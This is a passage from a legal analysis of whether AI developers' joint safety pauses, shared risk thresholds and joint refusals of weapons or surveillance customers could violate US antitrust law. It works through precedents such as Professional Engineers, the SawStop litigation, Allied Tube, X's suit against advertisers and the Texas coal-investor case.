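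If the agreement covers only people who have asked for help with a weapon, lawful customers lose nothing. Because of what the Court said about unlicensed dentistry, the developers cannot rely on the customers' criminality alone. They can rely on the absence of harm to competition, since there is no legitimate trade in such help to restrain and the agreement shuts out no competitor. This narrow agreement resembles the hockey bylaw, and its protection does not depend on limiting what lawful customers can buy.

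An agreement to delay all new models for six months would probably fail the test, because its whole benefit comes from customers not being able to buy something. Alder can take six more months by itself, so it would not need the agreement even if it argued that the delay improves the product by allowing more safety work. It wants Birch and Cedar to promise the same delay because its customers might otherwise leave, and that threat is what competition consists of. The careful engineer who feared being underbid was in the same position.

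In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead reaches a similar conclusion and adds that a pause works only if the companies commit to it, tell each other about failed tests, verify that everyone has stopped and punish anyone who has not. Each of those features would also help a plaintiff prove the agreement. In September, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

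### Whether a catastrophe would be different

Some lawyers think the danger from AI is unusual enough to justify a different answer. Felstead sees some merit in this view. He thinks a court might view a monitored pause triggered by a failed test more favourably, because the risks are catastrophic and widespread and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction.

The best support for this argument is the Court's own reasoning. Stevens treated safety as one of the things a buyer bargains for, along with price and durability. A client who wants a sound building can hire a careful engineer, and a patient whose insurer refuses proper treatment can look for another insurer. But someone who dies in an epidemic that a terrorist created with an AI model never chose the model, so competition for customers gives the developer little reason to protect that person. The threat of lawsuits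 may not be enough either, because a company could not pay the damages for a million deaths.

This probably does not distinguish AI from engineering, however, since bridges also collapse on people who did not hire the engineer. The Court referred to harm "to the public at large" and still refused to hear the defense. The remaining difference is scale. A judge who gave weight to it would have to decide how likely a catastrophe is and how much a six-month delay would reduce the risk, and the two sides' experts would disagree on both. Under the ruling in the engineers' case, judges do not have to decide such questions.

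The developers could instead argue that a catastrophe would harm competition. A disaster might lead governments to shut down the whole industry, so a pause now would preserve the market for later. The Court ruled out that argument too. Stevens wrote that its early cases had already rejected the idea that an industry's special characteristics can make monopolistic arrangements better than competition at promoting trade.

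It is also unclear whether to trust the companies' judgment. The AMA was sincere, but for years it was wrong about which patients chiropractors could help. A developer that is ahead when a pause begins also gains commercially, because nobody can overtake it with a new model. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from antitrust experts on whether cooperation over AI safety needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption, though several wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One mentioned a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. Another thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids offsetting competitive harm with other benefits, and feared that if safety counted, every fashionable social goal would soon count too.

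*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (2021) suggests a different approach, in which a professional body for AI engineers, comparable to the AMA, could forbid its members to build unsafe AI. The paper claims only that there is a respectable argument for judging such a ban under the rule of reason instead of condemning it per se. It does not predict that the ban would survive. The precedents are not encouraging, since the engineers' society and the AMA were both professional bodies and both lost their antitrust cases. Avoiding the per se rule would still help, because a ban on a few plainly reckless practices might do very little harm to competition.

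That is also where the argument from catastrophe is most likely to help. A judge who is worried about an engineered epidemic has some freedom to say that courts lack experience with such agreements, and to apply the rule of reason. The judge has much less freedom to accept public safety as the justification at the next step, because only the Supreme Court can overrule *Professional Engineers*. Developers could cite Blackmun's separate opinion if they asked the Court to do so, but he was writing about professions with a tradition of regulating themselves, and only one other justice joined him.

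Congress can reach a different answer, and competitors may lobby it together. After the engineers lost, the court order barred the Society from publishing any statement that competitive bidding was unethical, over Chief Justice Warren Burger's objection that this violated its freedom of speech. The order still allowed the engineers to try to influence the government. Alder, Birch and Cedar may likewise jointly ask Congress for a law requiring every developer to stop work when a model fails a specified test. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy, but also the least likely in the near term.

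## SawStop and shared safety standards

The engineers lost because their safety rule suppressed competition on price. Table saw makers were later accused of nearly the opposite, agreeing to keep a safety device off their products. The rulings in that case, and in several older disputes about industry standards, show how far competitors may go in jointly deciding how safe a product should be. AI developers have also made joint safety commitments, most recently in Paris in November 2026.

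### The saw that stops

In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer, invented a device that senses when a person touches the blade of a table saw, then stops the blade and pulls it back, so the user gets a nick instead of a serious injury. His company, SawStop, offered to license the device to the big manufacturers for about 8% of a saw's wholesale price. Ryobi's lawyer wanted to adopt the device as fast as possible, and a Black & Decker employee called a deal inevitable, but the talks had collapsed by June 2002.

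SawStop alleged that the table-saw makers met separately in October 2001, during the annual meeting of their trade association, the Power Tool Institute. There, it said, they agreed that either all of them would adopt the device or none would, and then decided that none would. According to SawStop, they feared lawsuits. If one big manufacturer sold a saw that protected people's fingers, customers injured by other companies' saws could cite it as proof that ordinary saws were needlessly dangerous. If nobody adopted the device, the manufacturers could keep telling juries that it was impractical.

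SawStop next asked Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private body whose safety standards manufacturers widely follow, to require the device on every table saw. UL's panel on table saws, which included employees of the manufacturers, rejected the proposal. SawStop began selling its own saws in 2004, with a tiny share of the market. In 2014 it sued nearly two dozen companies under section 1 of the Sherman Act, alleging a boycott and two conspiracies to manipulate UL's standards. The trial judge dismissed all of the claims.

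### The majority and the dissent

In *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (2015), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four nearby states, revived the boycott claim by two votes to one. At that stage the judges had to assume that SawStop's factual allegations were true and decide only whether they made an agreement plausible. Parallel conduct alone was not enough, since each manufacturer might have decided independently that an untested device was not worth the price. Judge Steven Agee found that SawStop had alleged enough additional detail, including the meeting, at least six of the people there, the vote and the motive. SawStop also alleged that the defendants held 85% of the market and had agreed to leave no paper trail.

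Agee thought the companies could have conspired even though they left the talks in different ways. Ryobi had agreed to a license, then stopped answering when SawStop asked it to correct a minor ambiguity. Black & Decker had offered a 1% royalty on terms that SawStop thought it was meant to refuse. Agee reasoned that companies trying to hide a boycott would be unlikely to all walk out at once. He thought the alleged agreement came close to the classic boycott that is illegal per se, but he did not decide whether the per se rule applied because the parties had barely argued the point.

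Judge Harvie Wilkinson dissented on the boycott claim. He thought such varied behavior pointed to separate decisions. Ryobi's offer, which started at 3%, came three months after the supposed pact. SawStop itself estimated that its device might not be on every saw until 2008, and the device did nothing about kickback, when a saw throws the wood back at the user. Wilkinson also doubted that 22 companies could keep a secret. Judge James Wynn, who sided with Agee, replied by pointing to the vitamin cartels of the 1990s, in which 21 manufacturers had kept their collusion secret for years.

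Wilkinson worried more that defendants often settle weak antitrust cases to avoid the cost of producing documents and the risk of triple damages. Companies that fear such suits may stop talking to each other about safety, when they should be comparing hazards. AI developers have the same fear. But SawStop's complaint was about a vote not to buy, and a company can discuss a hazard with its competitors without voting on what each will do about it.

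All three judges rejected the claims about UL's standards. The manufacturers had voted under UL's ordinary rules, and each had its own reasons to vote against an expensive requirement. SawStop could still sell its saws with UL's approval. Its complaint was that UL had not required other manufacturers to use SawStop's technology, and Agee found it hard to see how that harmed competition.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the manufacturers' appeal in 2016, but SawStop lost because it had sued too late. A plaintiff has four years to bring an antitrust claim, and the talks had ended in 2002. SawStop argued that the manufacturers had hidden the boycott until 2010, when a former Ryobi engineer testified about the vote in an injured user's lawsuit. But the evidence showed that SawStop had suspected a boycott much earlier. In 2000 a Black & Decker official warned Gass that the industry would "get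 together and squish" SawStop if he asked federal regulators to require the device. Gass told a newspaper in 2004 that the saw makers were colluding, and in 2006 a law firm warned him that time might have run out. In *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (2018), the same three Fourth Circuit judges agreed that the claim had expired by 2007 at the latest.

No court decided whether there had been a boycott. According to the 2018 opinion, the manufacturers voted in 2001 to pool their test data and jointly develop a rival finger-sensing device. That is more ambiguous than a pact to do nothing, because joint research is usually lawful but can also give a whole industry an easy way to delay adopting safety technology.

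A similar dispute could arise in AI. A start-up might invent a monitor that catches requests for help with biological weapons far better than anything Alder, Birch or Cedar has built. Each company may decide on its own not to buy it, even for a bad reason, such as Alder's fear that buying it would make its older models look careless in court. But if the three companies' lawyers meet and agree that none of the companies will buy it, they have made the kind of agreement that SawStop alleged.

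### A standard set too low

The Justice Department made a similar accusation in January 1969, when it sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 the defendants had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The public knew the arrangement as a cooperative smog research program in which the companies shared patents royalty-free. The government alleged that they had also agreed to introduce new controls only on dates they set together, and that in 1964 they had tried to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models.

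The carmakers settled that October without admitting anything. The judge approved a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order, that forbade them to agree to delay pollution controls. It also required them to grant royalty-free licenses to the patents they had shared to anyone who asked. Because there was no trial, the decree is a weak precedent, and nobody can be sure how much cleaner cars would have been without the alleged agreement.

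The logic of the accusation applies to AI. Few drivers would pay extra for a cleaner exhaust, because the benefit goes mostly to other people. A carmaker's main reason to act early was that regulators might then require the same of everyone, which would hurt its slower competitors. An agreement to move together removes that pressure on the slower companies. A frontier developer that shows it can reliably block a dangerous use puts similar pressure on other developers, and they would lose nothing by persuading it to wait.

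### A standard that shuts out a product

Competitors can also set a standard that a rival's product cannot meet. Radiant Burners made a gas burner for heating, which it said was safer and more efficient than burners already on sale. The American Gas Association twice refused it a seal of approval. Radiant Burners alleged that the tests were not objective, that makers of competing burners influenced them, and that the gas utilities in the association would not supply gas for burners without the seal. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that these facts, if proved, would violate section 1. Refusing to supply gas would have kept customers from using the burner at all, while a bad test result alone might have driven away only some of them.

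In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a competitor got the same effect with a single letter. The society wrote a safety code for boilers that most states had made law. Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, and it had just won a customer from the dominant maker, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller executive who sat on the society's boiler subcommittee helped draft an inquiry to the society about such devices. The subcommittee's chairman, who was part of the plan, wrote a reply suggesting that they were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed it to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had gained nothing, because its volunteers had used its authority.

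*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a vote on the National Electrical Code. Builders traditionally ran electrical wires through steel pipe, and Indian Head wanted the code to allow plastic pipe. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel pipe, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and paid for them to attend its meeting. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules, but a jury found that they had subverted its process, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Allied argued that it was only trying to influence the state governments that adopt the code, but the Court held that the protection for lobbying did not apply because private companies with a financial interest had made the decision.

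These cases do not make every unfavorable standard illegal. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a manufacturer complained that the institute had held up certification of its new sucker rods, which drive the pumps in oil wells. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the institute because it had only given an opinion, and oil companies remained free to buy rods without its certificate. The court held that a mistake by a standards body does not prove an antitrust violation unless the process was a cover for a conspiracy. If every rejected manufacturer could sue, courts would have to review technical disputes, and fear of triple damages would discourage useful standards.

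A standard therefore carries much less antitrust risk if buyers can ignore it, as they could in *Consolidated Metal*. But the steel companies lost even though they had no agreement with builders to boycott plastic pipe, because they had packed the vote on a code that many governments enforced.

### What AI developers have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organizations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, signed voluntary commitments. The UK and Republic of Korea governments published the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each organization promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds, the levels of risk it would consider intolerable without further safeguards. If it could not keep a model's risk below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

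The Seoul promise by 16 competitors to withhold products sounds like an output restriction, though a mild one, because each company sets its own thresholds and may revise its approach if it explains the change publicly. If Alder's threshold is strict and Birch's is loose, both can keep the promise while Birch sells what Alder withholds. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. If those thresholds became law, companies would not be conspiring by obeying them.

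Some of the same companies work together more closely in the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes the forum's role as identifying best practices and supporting the development of standards. The forum has published guidance on testing models, choosing thresholds and using outside assessors. It also helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures whether a model can solve practical problems in virus research. In March 2025, the members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

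In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on November 9, 2026, governments and companies committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The next day's list, in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine governments, including the United Kingdom and Japan, but only nine companies, without Sakana AI. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. A French safety group said the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The declaration creates little antitrust exposure, mainly because it sets no shared limits on risk.

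### Sorting the promises by exposure

| Promise | Who has made it | Antitrust exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Publish your own policy | Seoul signers | Very low |
| Use common tests | Paris signers, in principle; Forum members, in part | Low |
| Adopt common thresholds | Forum members, tentatively, for biology | Moderate if crossing one means more tests; high if it means withholding the model |
| Refuse anyone who does not comply | Nobody | Highest |

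A company that publishes its own policy remains free to change it, and customers can compare it with a competitor's. The Paris signers' promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks also counts as individual policy. Their promise to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control mostly does too, because they did not agree on when to use those mechanisms.

Common tests help customers compare products, and the Paris signers agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. In March 2025, however, the Forum published preliminary thinking among its members about which results of biological safety tests companies should publish, share only with trusted experts or keep private. A binding rule on this would raise the same problem as the Indiana dentists' agreement to withhold X-rays from insurers, though the members would have a better justification,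 since some results could help a person make a weapon. A rule that also restricted results embarrassing to the companies would be hard to defend.

Suppose that Alder, Birch and Cedar each have a new model that answers 65% of a virology test correctly. Alder withholds any model that scores above 60% until it has better safeguards. Birch's limit is 70% and Cedar's is 80%. Without an agreement, Alder withholds its model, and a vaccine maker can buy from the other two. If all three agree on a 60% limit, the vaccine maker can't buy from any of them. If they agree that everyone's limit will be 80%, Alder sells a model it would otherwise have withheld. The government accused the carmakers of this kind of agreement, and nobody would complain about it because every customer gets served. If the three instead agree that nobody's limit will exceed 80% but anyone may be stricter, Alder can still withhold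 its model and the vaccine maker can still buy from Birch or Cedar. The only loss is that Cedar can no longer raise its limit above 80%.

The Frontier Model Forum's members are somewhere near the start of this process. The annual report refers to an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold for biological risk, which the Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) discusses. Crossing the threshold may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards, but the report does not say that members must stop selling. However, the Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) explains that members' own frameworks typically set points at which they may pause a model's development or deployment. If every member adopted the same point and the same response, a plaintiff would argue that they had agreed to pause together, which is the accusation now before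 a court in California. Members would be safer from such a claim if each recorded its own reasons for the level it chose.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest cloud platforms and belong to the Forum. If they agreed not to host any developer that ignored the Forum's guidance, they would be doing what the gas utilities did in *Radiant Burners*. They also sell their own models, so they would be shutting out competitors, and a court might well apply the per se rule. Microsoft could lawfully impose the same condition on its own if it had no monopoly to protect.

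### The safeguards courts look for

Standards have to exclude some products to mean anything, so courts mostly look at how a standards body reached its decision. In the first SawStop ruling, Judge Agee adopted a test from a 1988 opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge. The plaintiff must ordinarily show that the standard closed off a market and that someone used unfair or improper practices to obtain the standard. Such practices include lies, bribes and financial pressure on the standards body. They don't include honest mistakes, and the body doesn't need a perfectly scientific basis for its choice.

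Anyone the standard affects should be able to make proposals, argue for them and vote. Competitors may take part, since they know the product best, but after *Hydrolevel* they should not interpret the rules for a rival's product. Under *Allied Tube*, obeying the written procedure is no defense for a company that buys a majority of the votes. A 2004 statute that relieves some standards bodies of triple damages similarly requires openness, a balance of interests, due process, a right of appeal and consensus. The relief does not cover the companies that take part.

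The Forum would not do well on a test of balanced representation. Its board has one person from each of six large companies, and a member must have the resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It consults outside experts, but small developers and customers have no vote. This matters little while its guidance is only advice, but it would matter more if hospitals, insurers or governments began to require compliance with it, as most states did with the boiler code.

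The content of a standard can also favor one kind of company. SawStop objected that a 2007 change to UL's rules specified the shape of a blade guard instead of setting a level of protection and letting each manufacturer decide how to reach it. The nearest AI equivalent would be a rule that a developer must be able to switch off every copy of its model. Companies such as Mistral that let anyone download their models could not comply, even if their models were no more dangerous than others. The Paris signers avoided this by limiting the shutdown promise to operations within each developer's control and recognizing the benefits of open models. Mistral and Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models, were among the signers.

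The Paris clause most likely to cause trouble later is a promise of strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". A company that follows a standard written by an authority is obeying the government, but if the largest developers wrote the standard, an authority's recognition would not protect them from a claim that they had rigged it. A small developer whose model failed the standard could ask a court for the minutes of the developers' meetings, to find out who proposed the wording and whether anyone outside the group had a chance to object.

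## The advertisers and the coal investors: joint refusals on principle

The saw makers and the steel companies had money at stake in the standards they voted on. Companies also make joint commitments on moral grounds, as AI developers would if they agreed to keep their models out of weapons or surveillance. Two federal judges in Texas have ruled on lawsuits over such commitments. In August 2025, one let thirteen states go ahead with a suit against three investment firms that had pledged to fight climate change. In March 2026, the other dismissed a claim by X, Elon Musk's social network, that advertisers had conspired to boycott it.

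### The advertisers who left X

In 2019 a gunman broadcast his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. Large brands responded by forming the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), part of the World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body. GARM wrote standards for brand safety, the practice of keeping advertisements away from content that could embarrass the advertiser. They listed material that no advertisement should appear beside, such as terrorist propaganda, and sorted less extreme material by risk so that each brand could choose its own limit. Fortune (2024) reported that the group also wanted to influence how social networks moderated content.

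Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022, and many brands stopped advertising there. X sued in August 2024, relying on a report by the Republican-controlled House Judiciary Committee that concluded GARM had signaled its members to leave. The Star's *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026) summarizes X's claim that the advertisers together withheld billions of dollars, against their own economic interests. Courts take claims that companies acted against their own interests seriously, because a company that gives up worthwhile advertising for no reason of its own may be counting on its competitors to do the same.

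The advertisers answered that each had decided for itself where to spend its money. Some of X's own exhibits supported them. Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content*, a commentary scathing about the lawsuit, quotes an email in which GARM's leader told an advertiser that such decisions were "completely within the sphere of each member". In another email he suggested that an advertiser talk to Twitter and make up its own mind. These emails are not conclusive, because people organizing a secret boycott might write the same thing. But few brands want to appear next to extremist posts, so they also had an obvious reason to leave without any prompting.

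Without deciding whether the advertisers had acted together, Judge Jane Boyle held that X would lose even if they had, because it had not suffered an antitrust injury. A private plaintiff must show that its loss came from the kind of harm to competition that the law exists to prevent, typically higher prices or lower output. X's only loss, in a passage quoted by Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that defended Tyson Foods, was that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X". Nobody alleged that a rival network had organized the boycott to take X's business. GARM was made up of the customers themselves, and it did not act as a middleman that bought advertising space to resell and kept X away from them. Boyle dismissed the case with prejudice, so X may not file an improved complaint.

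X appealed, and its strongest argument is that buyers can break antitrust law too. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, argues that when members of a trade association bargain jointly with a trading partner, they harm that partner directly, as happened in the cases of the engineers and the Indiana dentists. Those cases help X less than they seem to, because the government brought them and only private plaintiffs have to show antitrust injury. A better precedent for X is *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), in which the Supreme Court let beet growers sue three sugar refiners that had agreed on how much to pay for beets. But the comparison is difficult for X because GARM's members were not trying to get advertising more cheaply.

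The World Federation of Advertisers settled with X in July 2026. GARM had closed within days of the lawsuit, and the settlement includes a pledge not to restart it, according to MediaPost's *WFA, X Settle GARM Suit* (2026). X's appeal against ten advertisers continues. The Justice Department backed X in August, as MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026) reported. Mars, CVS, Nestlé and others have asked the Fifth Circuit to uphold the dismissal.

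Even if the ruling survives, it will protect AI developers much less than advertisers, because developers are sellers. If Alder, Birch and Cedar all refuse to supply a drone maker, the drone maker, unlike a seller whose customers have gone elsewhere, is a buyer that has to pay more or do without, which is a typical antitrust injury under Boyle's own definition.

### The Omnicom order

The FTC acted against advertising boycotts without waiting for the courts. In June 2025 it set a condition on Omnicom's $13.5 billion purchase of Interpublic, which would create the world's largest advertising agency group. The commission reasoned that having fewer big agencies would make it easier for them to coordinate. Its order, which became final that September, forbids Omnicom to agree with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological views. Omnicom may still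 follow each advertiser's own choice of where its advertisements run.

The order therefore separates joint from individual refusals much as section 1 of the Sherman Act does. Omnicom accepted it to complete a merger, so it does not establish whether any past boycott was illegal. It does show that the government can negotiate a rule that it might not win in court. An AI developer that needed approval for a merger could face a similar demand, especially if officials regarded its restrictions on military or police customers as ideological.

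### How a climate pledge became evidence

BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard are asset managers, companies that invest other people's savings. They own shares in nine publicly traded American coal producers, and in seven of the nine their combined stake is between about 25% and 34%. In 2021 all three joined the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, whose members pledged to use their influence as shareholders to move every company they invested in towards net zero carbon emissions by 2050. BlackRock and State Street had joined a similar group, Climate Action 100+, in 2020.

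Texas and other states sued in November 2024, alleging that the three firms had agreed to press the coal companies to produce less. They relied on section 1 of the Sherman Act and section 7 of the Clayton Act. Section 7 forbids buying or using shares in a way that may substantially lessen competition, but it exempts passive investors. The states said that between 2019 and 2022 the price of thermal coal, which power stations burn, rose by 25.5% while the companies' output of it fell by 19.2%. In the South Powder River Basin, a Wyoming coalfield, privately owned producers raised their output by 6.1% over the same period while the companies in which the three firms held shares cut theirs by 18.2%.

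In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas rejected the states' argument that signing the pledges was direct evidence of a conspiracy. Each firm had made a promise to the public, not necessarily to the other signers. But he treated the signatures as parallel conduct. BlackRock and Vanguard had joined Net Zero Asset Managers on the same day, and State Street followed within weeks. All three then repeated its goals in public and pressed coal companies on climate by voting against directors or meeting executives.

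Since parallel conduct is not enough by itself, Kernodle looked for plus factors, which are additional facts that make an agreement more likely than a coincidence. He found a shared moral motive to fight climate change, an economic motive, and pressure on the coal companies to disclose their future production. Together these made an agreement plausible, although he called the question "a close call".

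The moral motive is the least convincing of these. People who share a conviction often act alike without agreeing to, so a shared belief about climate change would explain the firms' similar votes whether or not they had conspired. The economic motive is better evidence. The firms had billions of dollars in coal shares, which could gain value if coal prices rose, and each was more likely to influence a coal company if the other two were also pressing it. The reasoning should still worry AI developers, because under it a sincere moral reason can help prove an agreement but, as in the engineers' case, cannot excuse one.

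The disclosure claim also has an equivalent in AI. The states alleged that the emissions forecasts the investors demanded would let each coal company calculate how much coal its competitors planned to mine. Frontier developers that jointly promised to publish the computing power they intended to use for training might reveal their planned release dates to one another.

The FTC and the Justice Department had supported the states in a joint filing in May 2025. According to the FTC's announcement, they argued that public, industry-wide initiatives can violate the antitrust laws even when the participants justify them by social concerns. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was helping President Trump to fight "left-wing ideologues". His statement suggests that the risk from federal agencies depends partly on who is in office, but states and private plaintiffs can sue under any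 administration.

### How the investors answered

The asset managers compared the climate groups to ordinary trade associations and cited *Consolidated Metal*, the case about oil-well rods, in which buyers were free to ignore the association's certificate. Kernodle replied that the climate groups had sought commitments from their members, and that their goals threatened a whole industry instead of one substandard product. The firms also argued that their conduct differed too much for a conspiracy, since Vanguard never joined Climate Action 100+ and the others had not cast identical votes. In response, Kernodle cited the first SawStop ruling, under which parallel conduct need not be identical.

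The coal investors' best evidence was the terms on which they had joined, which said that they would go on acting independently, according to their clients' wishes and their legal duties to them. Kernodle did not reject this argument, but he held that the scope of the commitments was a disputed fact, which he could not settle before seeing the evidence. A clause preserving each signer's independence may therefore fail to get a case dismissed early, even if it would win at trial.

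The firms also disputed the figures. Coal output collapsed in 2020, at least partly because of the pandemic, so a comparison starting that year shows output rising. The firms added that American coal production had been falling for decades. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) finds this argument persuasive and attributes the decline to cheaper renewable energy. Kernodle thought it failed to explain why the companies had not produced more when prices jumped. The increase at the private mines gives the states a useful comparison, though private and public mines may differ in other ways, such as the contracts they had already signed.

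Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. The Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* lists the terms. Vanguard will pay $29.5 million, and for five years it will neither urge any company to cut its carbon emissions nor belong to any organization that requires its members to make climate commitments. Net Zero Asset Managers relaunched the same day without its 2050 goal and without any of the largest American firms, although 18 of the top 20 had once belonged. BlackRock and State Street are still contesting the case. In March they asked for judgment on part of it, and the states opposed the request in April.

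No court has found that the asset managers conspired, but the lawsuit has already changed what they promise. Morgan Lewis' *Antitrust Scrutiny of ESG Initiatives by State Attorneys General Heats Up* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies with public environmental goals to make sure that their statements accurately reflect a strategy of their own. A press release about independent judgment will not help a company whose emails show that it was waiting for a competitor to sign.

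### When a boycott is protected speech

The First Amendment protects some boycotts completely. In 1966 Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, asked local officials to desegregate schools, hire Black police officers and end abusive treatment. When the officials did not satisfy them, several hundred people at an NAACP meeting voted to stop buying from the town's white merchants. Volunteers stood outside the shops and wrote down the names of Black customers who went in, and organizers read the names aloud at meetings. The merchants sued, and a Mississippi judge ordered the boycotters to pay more than $1.25 million, partly under the state's antitrust law.

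In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It held that states have broad power to regulate economic activity but cannot prohibit a peaceful political boycott. The organizers were liable only for losses caused by violence. A few people had fired shots at houses and broken windows. The antitrust theory had dropped out of the case in the state's highest court, so the justices did not rule on it directly.

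The lawyers in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) also wanted something from a government, in their case higher pay. About 100 private lawyers in Washington, D.C., handled most of the criminal cases in which the city paid for the defense. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 out of court, rates set in 1970. After years of unsuccessful lobbying, they agreed to take no new cases starting September 6, 1983. Around 90% of them kept to the agreement, and within about two weeks the city raised the rate to $35.

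The Court accepted that the cause may have been worthwhile, since better pay gets defendants better lawyers, but it still held the boycott illegal per se. Justice Stevens, who had also written the opinions in the engineers' case and *Claiborne*, explained that the shoppers in Port Gibson had sought equal treatment and no special advantage for themselves, while the lawyers wanted higher pay. Almost every joint refusal to deal carries a message, as this boycott did, so an exception for messages would leave little of the law. The lawyers could lawfully lobby the city together, but they could not pressure it by jointly withholding their services.

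A company that refuses customers on its own gets much stronger protection than companies that refuse them jointly. In early 2026 a federal judge struck down a Texas law that made state bodies cut ties with financial firms that shunned oil and gas companies, ruling that the law violated the First Amendment (Carrier Management, 2026). Such rulings stop a government from punishing a company for its views, but they don't give the company a right to agree with its competitors on whom to refuse.

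### A joint ban on weapons or surveillance

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar agree that none of them will sell AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the two uses that Anthropic refused on its own in its dispute with the Pentagon. They would compare themselves to the shoppers in Port Gibson, because they aren't asking for money and would lose contracts. In a footnote to *Klor's*, the Supreme Court remarked that the Sherman Act is aimed mainly at combinations with commercial objectives. A federal appeals court applied a similar idea in 1980, when it ruled against Missouri in a suit the state had brought on behalf of its hotels and restaurants. Missouri had sued the National Organization for Women for urging groups not to hold conventions in states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment.

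But unlike the shoppers and the women's organization, the three developers are competing sellers. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. A joint promise would keep each developer from losing business that way, which is an economic advantage even if nobody raises a price. It would also work the way the lawyers' boycott did, because a government that needed the service would find every good supplier refusing at once. Even if the developers gave up money by refusing, the First Amendment might not protect them. In 1982, a few months before *Claiborne*, the Supreme Court ruled against a dockworkers' union that had refused to unload Soviet cargo to protest the invasion of Afghanistan. The case arose under labor law, but the Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the refusal, even though the union had not sought extra pay.

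A court would therefore probably treat the ban like the lawyers' boycott, though it might not condemn it per se. Kernodle declined to apply the per se rule to the asset managers because no court had seen such an arrangement before. That reasoning would help the developers less, because he also noted that competitors who agree to cut output in their own industry violate the rule. Under the rule of reason, the developers would need to show a benefit to competition. Alder can say that its model is too unreliable to aim a weapon, but this does not explain why Birch, whose model may be better, had to make the same promise.

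The government could also claim damages. Suppose Birch would have sold the Pentagon a targeting system for $100 million, and because of the ban the Pentagon pays a defense contractor $180 million for an equivalent one. The loss is $80 million, which is tripled, so the three developers are jointly liable for $240 million. They could not reply that the ban covered only illegal surveillance if, as in 2026, the Pentagon was asking to use the models for "all lawful uses".

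A looser public pledge already exists. In 2018 about 160 companies and organizations, including Google DeepMind, signed a statement promising not to take part in making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, organized it. If a plaintiff cited this pledge as the states cited the climate pledges, the signers would have a stronger defense than the asset managers. Many of them do not compete with each other, thousands of individual scientists also signed, and Google dropped the promise to avoid weapons from its own AI principles in February 2025 without any visible penalty from the others. The defense would be weaker if the three largest developers signed a new pledge in the same week and then each turned down the same Pentagon contract.

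The developers' customers have more freedom. Like the shoppers in Port Gibson, a million subscribers can openly agree to cancel their accounts until a developer gives up a military contract.

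## The dress designers' boycott and joint action against model copying

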